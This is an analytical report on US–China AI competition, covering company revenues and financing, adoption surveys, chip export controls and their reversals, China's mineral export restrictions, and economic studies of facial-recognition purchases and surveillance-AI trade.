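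The United States and China finance AI differently. Five large American technology companies raised a net $163 billion in debt in the first half of 2026, compared with $90 billion in all of 2025. In China, state funds and related bodies provide about a quarter of direct investment in AI. In chips and servers, state-backed investors provide 47 per cent, and banks, most of them also state-owned, provide another 14 per cent. A loss of confidence among lenders is probably the greater threat to American construction, while Chinese construction depends more on officials' continued commitment.

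### Who is ahead on which measure

The American share of the two countries' combined revenue is 105 ÷ (105 + 11), or 91 per cent. For computing power the share is 72 ÷ (72 + 10), or 88 per cent, and for downloads it is 15.8 ÷ (15.8 + 17.1), or 48 per cent.

| Measure | United States | China | US share of the two | Chinese share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annualised revenue of leading developers, September 2026 | $105 billion | $11 billion | 91% | 9% |
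| AI computing power acquired since 2022 | 72% of world total | 10% of world total | 88% | 12% |
| Investment in data centres or AI infrastructure, 2026 | $800 billion | $139 billion | 85% | 15% |
| Notable new language models, 2024–25 | 104 | 62 | 63% | 37% |
| Downloads of recent open-weight models, August 2024 to August 2025 | 15.8% of all downloads | 17.1% of all downloads | 48% | 52% |

The American leads in revenue and computing power are too large for plausible errors to reverse. If Anthropic's accounting overstated its revenue by a factor of two, the American share of revenue would still be 87 per cent. If China had twice as much computing power as Epoch counts, the United States would still have 78 per cent. China's lead in downloads is much less certain, because a slightly different way of assigning models to countries could remove it.

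Revenue and downloads diverge partly because some developers give their models away, which gains them users but loses them sales. Quoting only one of these measures therefore makes one country's strategy look more successful.

### Rivalry among the companies

The ranking of the American companies also depends on the measure. Anthropic reports the most revenue, but OpenAI's ChatGPT had about two thirds of chatbot traffic in late 2025, and Google's Gemini was the second most visited chatbot site in the United States, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT holds two thirds market share as Gemini and Grok gain ground*.

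Anthropic's revenue grew from $386 million in 2024 to $4.59 billion in 2025, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*. In 2026, its revenue was about $4.7 billion in the first quarter, $11.6 billion in the second and $17 billion in the third. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that growth fell from 144 per cent in the second quarter to 47 per cent in the third, and that the company returned to an operating loss. It spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter. Epoch estimates that Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold each year and OpenAI's threefold.

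Neither company owns most of the chips it uses. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held an estimated 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Anthropic rents mainly from Amazon and from Google, which is also a competitor. Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion in purchases and leases, nearly all for computing. That is 13 years of revenue at the rate of its latest quarter, so the commitment makes sense only if revenue keeps growing fast.

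Anthropic's revenue is also concentrated, with its five largest customers providing about a quarter of it in the first nine months of 2026. That is about $11 billion at an annual rate, as much as the six leading Chinese developers combined earn from all their customers.

The American lead therefore depends on a small group of companies that supply, finance and compete with one another. The US government can count their data centres as a national strength, but if one large developer could not pay its bills, several of the others would lose a major customer at once.

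### Adoption by firms and people

Comparisons of how widely the United States and China use AI contradict each other. *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, from the think tank CSIS, compares results from the software company SAS, the consultancy McKinsey and Microsoft.

| Source and date | What it measured | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAS with Coleman Parkes, July 2024 | Organisations that use generative AI | 83% | 65% |
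| McKinsey, March 2025 | Respondents who use AI | 56% (Greater China) | 57% (North America) |
| Microsoft, November 2025 | Working-age people who use AI | 15.4% | 26.3% |

The results conflict partly because the surveys measure different things. An organisation may count as a user if one department tries a chatbot, while SAS found American organisations slightly ahead in fully implementing AI. McKinsey's totals for Greater China and North America are almost equal, but the patterns of use differ. In Greater China, 25 per cent of respondents apparently used AI only for work and 31 per cent for both work and private purposes, compared with 15 and 42 per cent in North America.

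The United States has a higher percentage of users than China in Microsoft's data, but the same data imply that China has more users, about 150 million against 58 million. The Chinese figure may be far too low. 张 cites a count by the data firm QuestMobile of about 380 million monthly users for ByteDance's Doubao app alone. Some of the difference may be recent growth, and Microsoft may not count someone who opens an app once a month as a user.

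Only about 5 per cent of ChatGPT's roughly 900 million weekly users had a subscription in 2025, and about 6 per cent of those who used MiniMax's apps paid for them. Spending is better evidence of serious use than survey answers, though it doesn't prove that customers have become more productive. By September 2026 more than 11,900 customers had each brought Anthropic at least $100,000 in a year, up from about 950 a year earlier. The more recent group included over half of the 500 largest American companies.

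CSIS also points to some clearer differences. China had about 2 million factory robots in operation in 2024, while the United States had about 394,000. American firms make more use of cloud computing, which is how most companies get access to AI. Some of the AI that American companies adopt is Chinese. Airbnb, for example, uses Alibaba's Qwen model for customer service. Ding argues that wide adoption decides which economy gains most, but these surveys are too inconsistent to show which economy that will be.

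### Buyers in other countries

The best evidence on what people elsewhere choose comes from visits to chatbot websites. In *U.S.-China Competition for Artificial Intelligence Markets*, a RAND study, Wang and Siler-Evans (2026) examined traffic from 135 countries. They tracked seven American and thirteen Chinese services (Conversable Economist, *US-China Competition for AI Markets*, 2026). After DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, the Chinese share of visits rose from 3 to 13 per cent in two months. Visits to American sites also kept growing, and by August 2025 the Chinese share had fallen to about 7 per cent.

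Chinese services' share of visits varied widely between countries, passing 10 per cent in 30 countries and 20 per cent in 11. The services gained most in developing countries and in those with close political and economic ties to China. Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption 2025* finds DeepSeek strongest in China, Russia, Iran, Cuba and Belarus. Its use is also growing quickly in Africa, where partnerships with firms such as Huawei help promote it.

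Price explains less of this than one might expect. Wang and Siler-Evans found that Chinese models cost between a sixth and a quarter as much as American ones, but most people use free versions, so the difference affects companies that buy access in bulk rather than most users. Chinese models also support nearly as many languages as American ones. Chinese diplomats approach more countries about AI than American diplomats do, and approach them earlier and more often. Wang and Siler-Evans doubt that this affects ordinary users, though it may help win contracts with governments and large companies.

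The full-stack packages in the White House's July 2025 export order are meant for buyers of that kind. Sales of these packages would show up in contracts and chip deliveries but hardly at all in website traffic. Traffic data also leaves out phone apps, business software and models that people download and run themselves. Free Chinese models compete with only the model layer of such a package. A ministry that downloads a DeepSeek model still needs chips to run it on, and Huawei produces few compared with Nvidia.

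Some countries plan to own more of the hardware. Europe 2031 lists very large data centres announced in the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia, India, South Korea, Canada and Brazil, totalling almost 24 gigawatts, more than the 21 gigawatts it projects for Europe by 2031. Many of these projects may never reach their announced size. If they do, their owners will still depend mostly on foreign chips but will have more choice about which models to run and whom to serve.

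David Sacks wants 80 per cent of the world to use the American stack. American chatbots already received more than that share of visits to chatbot sites before his administration's export packages could have had much effect, but American models account for far less than 80 per cent of downloads of recent open models. Mixed systems make the target even harder to measure. If a bank in Nairobi ran a Chinese model on Nvidia chips in Microsoft's cloud, the American and Chinese governments could both count it as a success.

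### What market shares leave out

The price of an AI model doesn't reflect the harm its use may do to third parties. Anyone can download GLM-5.3 and use its cyber skills, and a criminal's download adds as much to China's market share as a hospital's. The same is true of subscriptions to closed American models, although their developers can at least cut off a customer. Companies have little commercial reason to prevent harm that falls on other people, and market figures don't measure how careful a developer is.

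An army's purchase also counts the same in revenue figures as an advertising agency's purchase of the same size. Military and police buyers may spend little compared with businesses, but what they do with AI can matter far more to a country's power or its citizens' freedom. Their purchases are hard to find in market data. In 2025 Zhipu earned 74 per cent of its revenue from systems it set up privately for individual customers, including government bodies, state-owned companies and banks. These systems do not appear in web traffic data, and an annual revenue figure does not show which of them a police force bought.

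If AI is a decisive technology, as some believe, one laboratory's breakthrough could matter more than a lead in every market. Current market shares are still relevant to who could attempt that breakthrough, because according to Silicon Valley's theory it requires an enormous amount of computing power, and most computing power is in the United States.

Investors do not seem to expect the leader to dominate all its rivals. Rhodium estimates that they value OpenAI at 34 times its annual revenue and Anthropic at 21 times, but Moonshot at 50 times and DeepSeek at 163 times. If they expected the leader to dominate soon, they would not pay so much for the followers. But the smaller companies' high valuations may simply reflect hopes of faster growth from a low base. Investors also have little reason to take the dominance doctrine into account, even if they think it may be true, because shares are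 worth buying only for the futures in which shareholders still get paid.

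## Chip export controls as a test of what states want

A government that stops its companies from selling chips gives up tax revenue and influence over the buyer, so its decisions about chips are better evidence of its aims than its speeches. The United States would sell China as many chips as China would buy if it wanted market share above all, but would withhold them if it wanted military superiority or to reach AGI first.

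The military and existential aims are harder to tell apart. A government worried about weapons would try to keep chips from China's armed forces. But military-civil fusion makes it hard to supply a Chinese company without also supplying the military, so that government might restrict sales to the whole country. A government that feared losing a race to AGI would care more about China's total computing power than about who bought the chips.

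| Decision | To gain market share | To gain military advantage | To reach AGI first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selling finished AI chips to China | Sell | Refuse anyone who might supply the armed forces | Refuse anyone who could train a frontier model |
| Selling chipmaking tools to China | Refuse, so that China has to keep buying chips | Refuse | Refuse |
| Letting Chinese firms rent computing power abroad | Allow | Allow if the work is harmless | Refuse in large amounts |
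| Easing controls in return for trade concessions | Yes, at the right price | Rarely | Never |

Controls on tools fit all three aims, so decisions about finished chips and rented computing power are more revealing.

### How a control works

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security decides which goods need an export licence and for which destinations. It turns down nearly every application that falls under a "presumption of denial", but may approve a sale under "case-by-case review" if the sale meets its conditions. It also keeps an Entity List of foreign companies that need a licence even for goods others can buy without one.

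The bureau sets performance thresholds for AI chips, and Nvidia has repeatedly designed chips to fit under them. The rules of October 2022 restricted chips that were both fast and quick to exchange data with other chips, so Nvidia made versions for China that exchanged data more slowly. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) explains that in October 2023 the bureau replaced the limit on connection speed with one on performance density, which is roughly a chip's computing power relative to its size. Nvidia then designed the H20, which met the new limits but was still very good at *inference*, or running models that are already trained.

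The bureau can also control chips that never pass through the United States, because their makers depend on American technology. Covington's *US Department of Commerce strengthens export controls on advanced computing* (2024) describes how a December 2024 rule extended this power to more foreign-made goods. This power gives Washington leverage over TSMC in Taiwan, which could make chips for Chinese designers as well as for Nvidia. Under the latest rules, factories need a licence to ship certain advanced chips unless the designer has American approval or comes from a trusted country. Israel is not on the trusted list, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), so its designers face immediate disruption unless they already have approval.

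Dependence on Taiwan also limits what Washington can offer. Sims reports in *Trump briefly considered breaking up Nvidia to spur competition, then backed off* that when Washington let Nvidia resume H20 sales in July 2025, TSMC's factories were full and new H20s could have taken nine months to make. A chip that TSMC makes for China may replace one meant for an American buyer.

### From military controls to worldwide licences

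The US government gave military reasons for the first controls. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the rules of October 2022 and October 2023 limited China's ability to buy and make chips "critical for military advantage". The 2023 rules also extended licensing to 43 countries to stop Chinese buyers from using middlemen. They covered more chipmaking tools as well, apparently to match Dutch and Japanese restrictions.

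In December 2024 the bureau added 140 organisations to the Entity List and restricted high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. *Commerce Department strengthens export controls through new interim rules* (2024) describes the aim as impairing China's production of chips for weapons, AI and advanced computing, and cites their military applications as the reason. Officials may have had other motives, since a department that needs a security reason to restrict exports will give one regardless of its motives. Concern about AGI had already played some part in the 2022 controls.

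That concern is easier to see in the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in its last days, in January 2025. It required licences for advanced chips worldwide, with exceptions for approved data-centre operators. It also restricted exports of the weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher export controls, new license exceptions aim to protect AI*. Fear of smuggling could explain the worldwide licences but not the control on weights, which treated the trained model itself as too dangerous for a rival to have.

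In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, after other countries complained that it shut them out of technology they needed. The rule is evidence of what Biden's officials feared, but it was not in place long enough to test whether worldwide licensing would work.

### The H20 and H200 reversals

Trump's government stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025 and allowed them again in July, days after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, made his case in the Oval Office. Huang argued that American chips should be the global standard and that leaving the Chinese market to local rivals was a grave mistake, according to Telegraph India's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang wins US chip sales reversal, boosts AI dominance*. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted to the American technology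 stack", as quoted in Phenomenal World.

In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the more powerful H200 in return for 25 per cent of the sales, as Exame's *Como Huang convenceu Trump a liberar as vendas da Nvidia* (2025) reports. A month later the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the change into effect. Baker McKenzie's *BIS revises license review policy for advanced computing commodities* (2026) describes it as a move from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. Exporters had to certify that American buyers had enough supply, that orders for China would not take factory capacity from those buyers, and that an independent laboratory in the United States had tested the chips. Testing brings the chips into the country, where, according to *US Commerce Department revises license review policy*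 (2026), they would presumably incur a 25 per cent tariff.

In a statement from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, said that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". This is an argument about markets, but the rule also capped shipments to China at half the number of H200s that went to customers in the United States, as Pillsbury explains. American customers could also buy newer chips that China could not. The cap shows that the government wanted more than sales, but it would hardly have been so high if the government had believed that China's computing power threatened the survival of the United States.

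Beijing turned down much of what Washington offered. According to Phenomenal World, Lutnick's remark angered Chinese officials, who told developers not to buy H20s, and the internet regulator later banned purchases of all Nvidia chips. In 2026 the United States licensed some H200 sales, but the Chinese government restricted them, according to a company filing cited in HeadTopics' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang urges Congress to allow some chip sales* (2026). Nvidia has since stopped shipping the H200 to China.

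China's leaders protected their own chip makers rather than buying every H200 they could get. That choice fits a long industrial contest better than a race to AGI, because leaders who thought the next two or three years would settle the balance of power would have had a strong reason to buy the chips. Chinese AI companies had different priorities and kept looking for Nvidia's chips elsewhere.

### Smuggled chips and rented ones

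Chips pass through so many intermediaries that an exporter may not know where they end up. Singapore accounted for 22 per cent of Nvidia's revenue in 2025 figures, but only 1 per cent of the company's chips were in use there, according to HeadTopics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia*. Much of this trade is legitimate, because companies can book a sale in Singapore and send the chips straight to another country, but it makes smuggling harder to detect. Epoch AI's estimates suggest smuggling on a large scale. According to Mollman and Feldman's *Jensen Huang hearing* (2026), Huang told a Senate committee on 3 December 2026 that he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China.

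Chinese companies could also get chips without smuggling. Washington created doubt about whether Chinese firms' foreign subsidiaries still needed licences when it dropped the Diffusion Rule. The bureau did not confirm until 31 May 2026 that a November 2023 requirement still applied to them, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D:5 and Macau-headquartered entities* (2026). NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* says it is unclear how many chips companies exported in that year, and that the bureau did not tell data centres to stop using the chips.

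Renting chips was even simpler, because the controls applied to shipments and not to remote use. Chinese companies could rent Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which they could not buy, in Southeast Asian data centres.

The bureau announced a rule on 16 November 2026 to close this gap, and it took effect three days later. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, unless the recipient has its headquarters in the United States and meets reporting requirements. They also need one to supply a data centre anywhere that gives companies from China, or from other countries under an American arms embargo, more than a set amount of computing power. The limit equals about 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Data centres that already exceed it have until 17 February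 2027 to get a licence.

The size of the limit suggests its purpose. The rule sets it at 12 million units of *total processing performance*, which is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. That equals 750 H100s at 16,000 units each. At 16 bits, a common precision for training, each H100 can perform 1,000 trillion operations a second. Even running at peak speed without interruption, 750 of them would need more than four years to perform 10^26 operations, the Diffusion Rule's threshold for a very advanced model. The limit leaves Chinese firms enough computing power for ordinary business and many military calculations, but not for training a frontier model.

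The exemptions also suggest that the government is worried about large general models. According to Asianet Newsable's *US Tightens Restrictions On Remote Access To Advanced AI Computing Power*, a data centre needs a licence for software that can generate new content, but not for software that only recommends products or videos. However, the same rule formally abolished the Diffusion Rule, including its control on model weights. In its statement, reproduced in HeadTopics' *US tightens AI chip export rules*, the bureau also promised to promote "the global adoption of American technology", so the administration had not given up its market aims outside China.

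### Huang's resignation and the split in Washington

The Commerce Department published the November rule but said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it. Lutnick's department had defended chip sales to China and was being criticised for not acting against Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore that bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia chips in two years, according to The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026). The secretary of state, Marco Rubio, had told senators in June that controls on chipmaking tools were crucial to keeping America's lead. Officials in the administration thus have a similar disagreement to the one between Amodei and Sacks over selling chips to China.

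From late October 2026, press reports linked Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, to Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive. American officials say she had contact with a Chinese spy agency, according to WXXI News' *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security* (2026). Nvidia's board accepted Jensen Huang's resignation on 11 November, and its filing gave no reason, according to The Vanguard USA's *Jensen Huang Resigns as Nvidia CEO; Colette Kress Is Interim* (2026). The board reinstated him on 23 November, after Trump had pressed for his return. He acknowledges the relationship but told Congress that he had not believed she was a spy and that American security had not suffered. Megaspeed denies diverting chips to China. The Commerce Department blacklisted the company in November, according to CBS News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies at public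 Senate hearing*.

Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls the November rule the first policy response to the scandal. The scandal probably affected the timing more than the idea, because lawyers had long expected a rule on remote access. These reports also don't establish that the relationship changed Nvidia's position on China. The company had a commercial reason to want sales there, and other chip makers lobbied against the controls too.

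Lobbying may explain the H20 and H200 reversals better than any theory of the race. Huang had at least six private meetings with Trump in 2025. Nvidia also reportedly gave $25 million towards a White House ballroom, and Huang told lawmakers that the White House had solicited the donation. If a well-connected company can win a reversal this way, the reversal is weaker evidence of what the government thinks it is competing for.

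Members of both parties in Congress treat chip exports as a security issue. The Republican senator John Kennedy said that China wanted the chips to make sophisticated weapons, "and so do we". Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, accused Huang of risking national security for profit (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). The committee has authorised a subpoena for Lutnick if he does not appear on 17 December.

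### Whether the controls hold China back

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has called the controls a failure. In May 2025 he said that Nvidia's share of China's AI chip market had fallen from nearly 95 per cent to 50 per cent since the start of the Biden administration. He argued that the controls had given Chinese companies "the spirit, the energy and the government support" to develop faster (SHINE, *Nvidia CEO Huang says US AI chip export controls a 'failure'*). Nvidia's losses are large, since he expected the Chinese market to be worth $50 billion in 2026.

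But Nvidia can lose the market to rivals that supply far less than it would have. Huawei has taken over much of Nvidia's position in China while producing a tiny fraction of Nvidia's output. Epoch AI forecasts that Huawei will fall further behind if it can't buy the foreign memory that the December 2024 rules restrict.

The behaviour of Chinese AI companies also suggests that they are short of good chips. According to The Tech Portal, Reuters reported in November 2026 that they were trying to secure capacity at overseas data centres before the new rule arrived. They would have less reason to do that if Chinese chips were as good and as plentiful as Nvidia's.

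Phenomenal World describes the success of DeepSeek's R1 model as a "catch-22" for export controls. Either DeepSeek built R1 without American chips, in which case China doesn't need them, or it obtained them illegally, in which case the controls don't work. But controls can slow a company without stopping it, so measuring their effect would require knowing what DeepSeek could have built with as many chips as it wanted.

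The effects of the controls are also hard to separate from those of other causes. China was already pushing for self-sufficiency during Trump's first term, before the 2022 rules. The United States introduced new tariffs in the same month as the H20 ban. Beijing has also kept Nvidia chips out since the summer of 2025. A simple comparison of Nvidia's sales before and after 2022 would therefore attribute some effects of Chinese policy to American policy.

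China's response when Washington eased the controls is more informative. If the bans had been the main reason for China's drive to make its own chips, permission to buy American ones should have weakened that drive, but Beijing told its companies to buy Chinese chips. It might have done so even without the bans. Or the bans may have convinced it that Washington could cut off supplies at any time. In that case, Huang is right that the bans sped up Chinese chipmaking, but renewed sales may come too late to reverse the effect.

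Both readings can therefore be true. The controls may leave China short of computing power for several years and also give it a stronger chip industry afterwards.

### China's controls on minerals

China has similar leverage over materials that chip factories and arms makers need. It produces 99 per cent of the world's primary gallium, about 80 per cent of its natural graphite and 36 per cent of its mined antimony, according to The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). It began restricting gallium and germanium exports in August 2023. In December 2024, after the Biden administration widened its chip controls, China banned exports of both metals and of antimony to the United States. Evertiq's *China suspends ban on gallium and germanium exports to the US* (2025) reports that the ban caused shortages and that some American companies routed shipments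 through third countries. Chinese buyers had also obtained American chips through third countries.

China restricted exports of seven rare earths in April 2025, when Trump announced new tariffs, and widened those controls in October, according to Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). These measures helped persuade Washington to retreat in the trade war. After Trump and Xi agreed on a truce that autumn, China suspended the December 2024 ban for a year. Exporters still needed licences, and the ban on sales to American military users stayed in force, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026).

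China has consistently refused to supply the American armed forces, but it imposes and suspends the civilian ban to bargain with the United States. When Washington announced the November 2026 rule, China's commerce ministry said that it violated understandings between the two presidents and threatened countermeasures. Eight days later the ministry extended the suspension anyway, though only until 27 January 2027. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, said in a syndicated report published by NDTV that new rare-earth controls would end the truce and that Trump was Xi's best option for preventing more chip controls.

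### Which contest each decision fits

| Period | Decision | Best fit |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 to December 2024 | US denies China advanced chips, tools and memory | Military, with some concern about AGI |
| January 2025 | US plans worldwide licences and a control on model weights | Existential race, though the rule was never in force in practice |
| April 2025 | US stops H20 sales | Military, or pressure in the trade war |
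| July 2025 to January 2026 | US allows H20 and then H200 sales | Market share, with a cap to protect the American lead |
| 2025 and 2026 | China restricts purchases of Nvidia chips | Long-term industrial independence |
| August 2023 to November 2026 | China restricts minerals, then suspends part of the ban | Bargaining over trade and chips; military for the part that remains |
| November 2026 | US limits rented computing power and shipments to five countries | Military or existential towards China; market share elsewhere |

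The existential view fits the American record least well in the year when officials talked most about winning the race. The administration published "Winning the AI Race" in the same month it allowed H20 sales again, and it later offered China the H200 in return for a quarter of the proceeds. The limit on rented computing power fits that view better, but a government that expected powerful AI to transform warfare gradually might set the same limit.

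The trade truce expires on 10 January 2027, and Beijing wants relief from the chip controls. If Washington gives up the November rule in exchange for minerals or farm exports, it will be hard to argue that the administration thought the nation's survival depended on the rule.

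## Purchase and trade records on AI surveillance

Washington and Beijing restrict chips and minerals to gain an advantage over each other, but governments that buy facial recognition usually want to watch their own people, and the seller may be American, Chinese or neither. Many people in Washington still see Chinese surveillance exports as part of a contest between democratic and authoritarian technology. If they are right, Chinese and American suppliers should have different customers, and the technology's effects should depend on where it comes from.

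The best-known early count was the AI Global Surveillance Index, which Steven Feldstein published through the Carnegie Endowment in 2019. One full-time researcher and some volunteers collected about 1,300 sources on 75 countries for it. The index recorded whether a country had AI surveillance, but it did not separate lawful uses from repression. Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025) later checked those sources for *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* and could confirm an international deal in only 313 of them. Their own search found 1,636 deals with buyers in 136 countries.

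### Protest and police purchases in China

The same economists had already studied what Chinese police buy, using the many government contracts that China publishes. For *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues collected almost 3 million of these contracts from 2013 to 2019 and matched the winners to a list of 7,837 Chinese firms that make facial recognition. They found 28,023 contracts with police forces, border guards and other public security bodies. In one, a city police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system that had to cover at least 30 million people.

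Their data on unrest came from GDELT, a project that uses software to extract events from news reports. The data included 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020. The economists sorted the events and contracts by quarter and by prefecture, the level of local government below the province. They then checked whether police bought more facial recognition in the quarter after unrest.

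When unrest rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much values typically vary), police purchases rose by 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. By the paper's summary figures, that is about 0.7 more contracts for about 18 more events, compared with an average of 1.7 contracts per prefecture each quarter. Police also bought more high-resolution cameras. A year after buying facial recognition, they hired fewer officers, and a larger share of the new recruits had desk jobs.

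Unrest and purchases might rise together for some other reason, such as rapid local growth. The economists therefore compared each prefecture with itself over time and removed nationwide changes. Accounting for local output, population and government revenue barely changed the result. Purchases were only slightly higher just before unrest but much higher in the quarter after it, which suggests that police were reacting to the unrest.

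A further test used the weather to check whether unrest leads police to buy facial recognition. A thunderstorm may keep a crowd at home but gives police no obvious reason to buy the technology, so if they buy more after unrest that the weather helped to cause, the unrest is probably the reason. A statistical procedure chose the best predictors of unrest from 18 weather measures, their combinations, and whether there was unrest elsewhere in China on the same day. The estimated effect on purchases was larger with this method, at 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

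The weather test has a weakness, because bad weather can also damage a local economy and so change what a government buys. The result held when the economists allowed for local income and revenue, which makes economic damage a less likely explanation. But local weather alone did not predict unrest well, so the method had to combine it with unrest elsewhere. That makes the test less like a natural experiment than it first appears.

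### Whether facial recognition reduced protest

It is harder to tell whether the purchases reduced unrest. Police buy most where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison could make facial recognition seem to cause protests. Beraja and colleagues compared how much unrest prefectures had in weather that usually brings people onto the streets. The weather led to less unrest where police had bought more facial recognition, and each additional standard deviation of past purchases reduced its effect by about a quarter. The reduction was more than half when police had also bought cameras, although cameras alone made no clear difference.

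The economists found no clear effect on unrest from AI bought by public hospitals, schools and banks. If the result arose because prefectures that buy a lot of AI are better governed, these purchases should also be associated with less unrest. The economists also found no sign that earlier unrest, which had led to many of the police purchases, explained the result.

The estimate of a quarter is imprecise. In two of the four versions of the calculation, it is significant only at the 10 per cent level, which is weak evidence by the usual standards of economics. It also measures how strongly unrest responds to the weather, not how much unrest there is. In the calculation that includes cameras, more equipment was associated with more unrest in average weather, and with less only when conditions clearly favoured protest. Police may have been buying more equipment where unrest was already growing.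 The study therefore does not establish how many protests facial recognition prevented.

A contract also doesn't show what the police did with the system. They may have arrested organisers or frightened people into staying at home, or the equipment may have stood idle in some places. GDELT counts only events that reach the news, and a fall in reported protest doesn't show whether people are content or afraid. The main analysis also leaves out provincial government contracts, which make up almost 40 per cent of public security AI contracts in Xinjiang, the region best known for intensive surveillance. The economists do not claim that China's political stability depends mainly on AI.

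### What police contracts did for the suppliers

Beraja and colleagues also followed the companies that won the contracts. They called a contract "politically motivated" if a public security body signed it after a quarter with above-median unrest in that prefecture. They inferred the motive from this timing, since the contracts do not state one. Within two years of its first such contract, a company had produced about ten more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of 49 per cent. About five of the ten were for commercial customers, such as shops, and three or four were for government.

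A police contract brings a company money and often access to data, such as street-camera footage, that it can use to improve other products. It may also bring political connections, which would help the company even if the police work did not. To separate these effects, the economists compared police suppliers with companies whose first contract came from another public body in a prefecture with as much unrest. The police suppliers still produced four to ten more products, depending on the calculation, though the smallest difference could be due to chance.

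Police suppliers were also 3 to 4 percentage points more likely to start exporting. The paper calls this a tripling, but the starting point was very low. Only about 1 per cent of companies with a politically motivated contract exported anything between 2014 and 2021.

These results are counts of new products, which may differ greatly in quality. The software that sorted the products by type of customer had a median accuracy of 72 per cent, so the split between commercial and government products is approximate. The economists found no sign that other facial-recognition companies were harmed, but they did not study other kinds of AI, which may have lost engineers or investment to facial recognition.

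The findings show how repression can pay for innovation. The Chinese state's wish to control protest created a market for facial recognition, whereas economists have often argued that autocracies discourage new technology because inventors fear the state will seize their profits. Democratic governments also support companies through security spending, as the Pentagon's research agency DARPA did with the early internet.

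### Who sells surveillance AI, and to whom

For their study of trade, the economists searched the websites and press coverage of companies in Feldstein's sources. They added 2,878 surveillance companies from a financial database. Software picked out possible deals and a person checked each one. Of the 1,636 deals between 2008 and 2021, China was the exporter in 250, or 15 per cent, and the United States in 215, or 13 per cent. The remaining 72 per cent came from 34 other countries. Germany was second to China in "smart city" systems, with 124 deals to China's 158.

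China has a small lead in the number of deals, but a much larger one after accounting for each country's other exports. Beraja and colleagues compared surveillance AI with other advanced products, such as those used in robotics and genomics, adjusting for distance and the size of both economies. China was 11.8 percentage points more likely to sell a given country surveillance AI than one of the other products, while other exporters were 35.6 points less likely to do so. The 47.4-point gap is the paper's main measure of China's advantage, which was far larger than any other country's.

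That comparison uses official trade statistics for other products, but its AI deals come mostly from announcements and news reports because trade statistics have no category for AI. If Chinese companies publicise foreign sales more than others do, the method will exaggerate their advantage. The economists knew the value of only about 5 per cent of the deals. Among those, the median Chinese deal was worth $22.5 million and the median deal from elsewhere $21.5 million, so there is no sign that Chinese deals were unusually small.

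The study treats countries that score low on Polity, a standard index of democracy, as autocracies or weak democracies. The table gives the average number of deals per buying country among the world's 100 largest economies.

| Source of the surveillance AI | Average deals per mature democracy | Average deals per autocracy or weak democracy |
|---|---|---|
| China | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| United States | 2.4 | 0.8 |
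| All other countries | 14.2 | 5.5 |
| Total | 18.2 | 8.5 |

Mature democracies imported more than twice as much surveillance AI per country as autocracies and weak democracies did, largely because they are richer. Among countries with similar wealth and similar imports of other high technology, autocracies and weak democracies were slightly more likely to buy it.

China and the United States have different customers for surveillance AI. Relative to its other advanced products, China was 22 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to autocracies and weak democracies than to mature democracies. The United States had no such tendency. American companies' own restrictions explain little of this difference. Of the 23 American companies in the data, only IBM, Microsoft and Google had a policy against some of these sales, and the first policy dated from 2018. Before then, American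 sales had favoured mature democracies even more strongly. Countries that received more Chinese aid did not buy more Chinese surveillance AI.

China's surveillance deals were split almost evenly between mature democracies and other countries. Autocracies and weak democracies made only about a quarter of their purchases from China, a tenth from the United States, and nearly two thirds from elsewhere. In one 2020 deal, an Israeli company sold Brazil's federal police tools for a drug-smuggling investigation.

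### When governments buy

In autocracies and weak democracies, a one-standard-deviation rise in unrest was associated with a 7 to 10 percentage point higher chance of importing Chinese surveillance AI in the same year. The economists found no such increase in mature democracies, in imports of American surveillance AI or in imports of China's other advanced products. But imports of Chinese weapons followed a similar pattern, which suggests that these governments were buying several tools of control at once.

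The timing is less exact than in the study of Chinese police because the data are annual. A deal in January and a protest in October count as happening together. The economists found no rise in purchases in the years before unrest, which is some evidence that unrest came first. But they had no equivalent of the weather-based test used in China, and a third cause, such as a disputed election, could have led to both the protests and the purchase.

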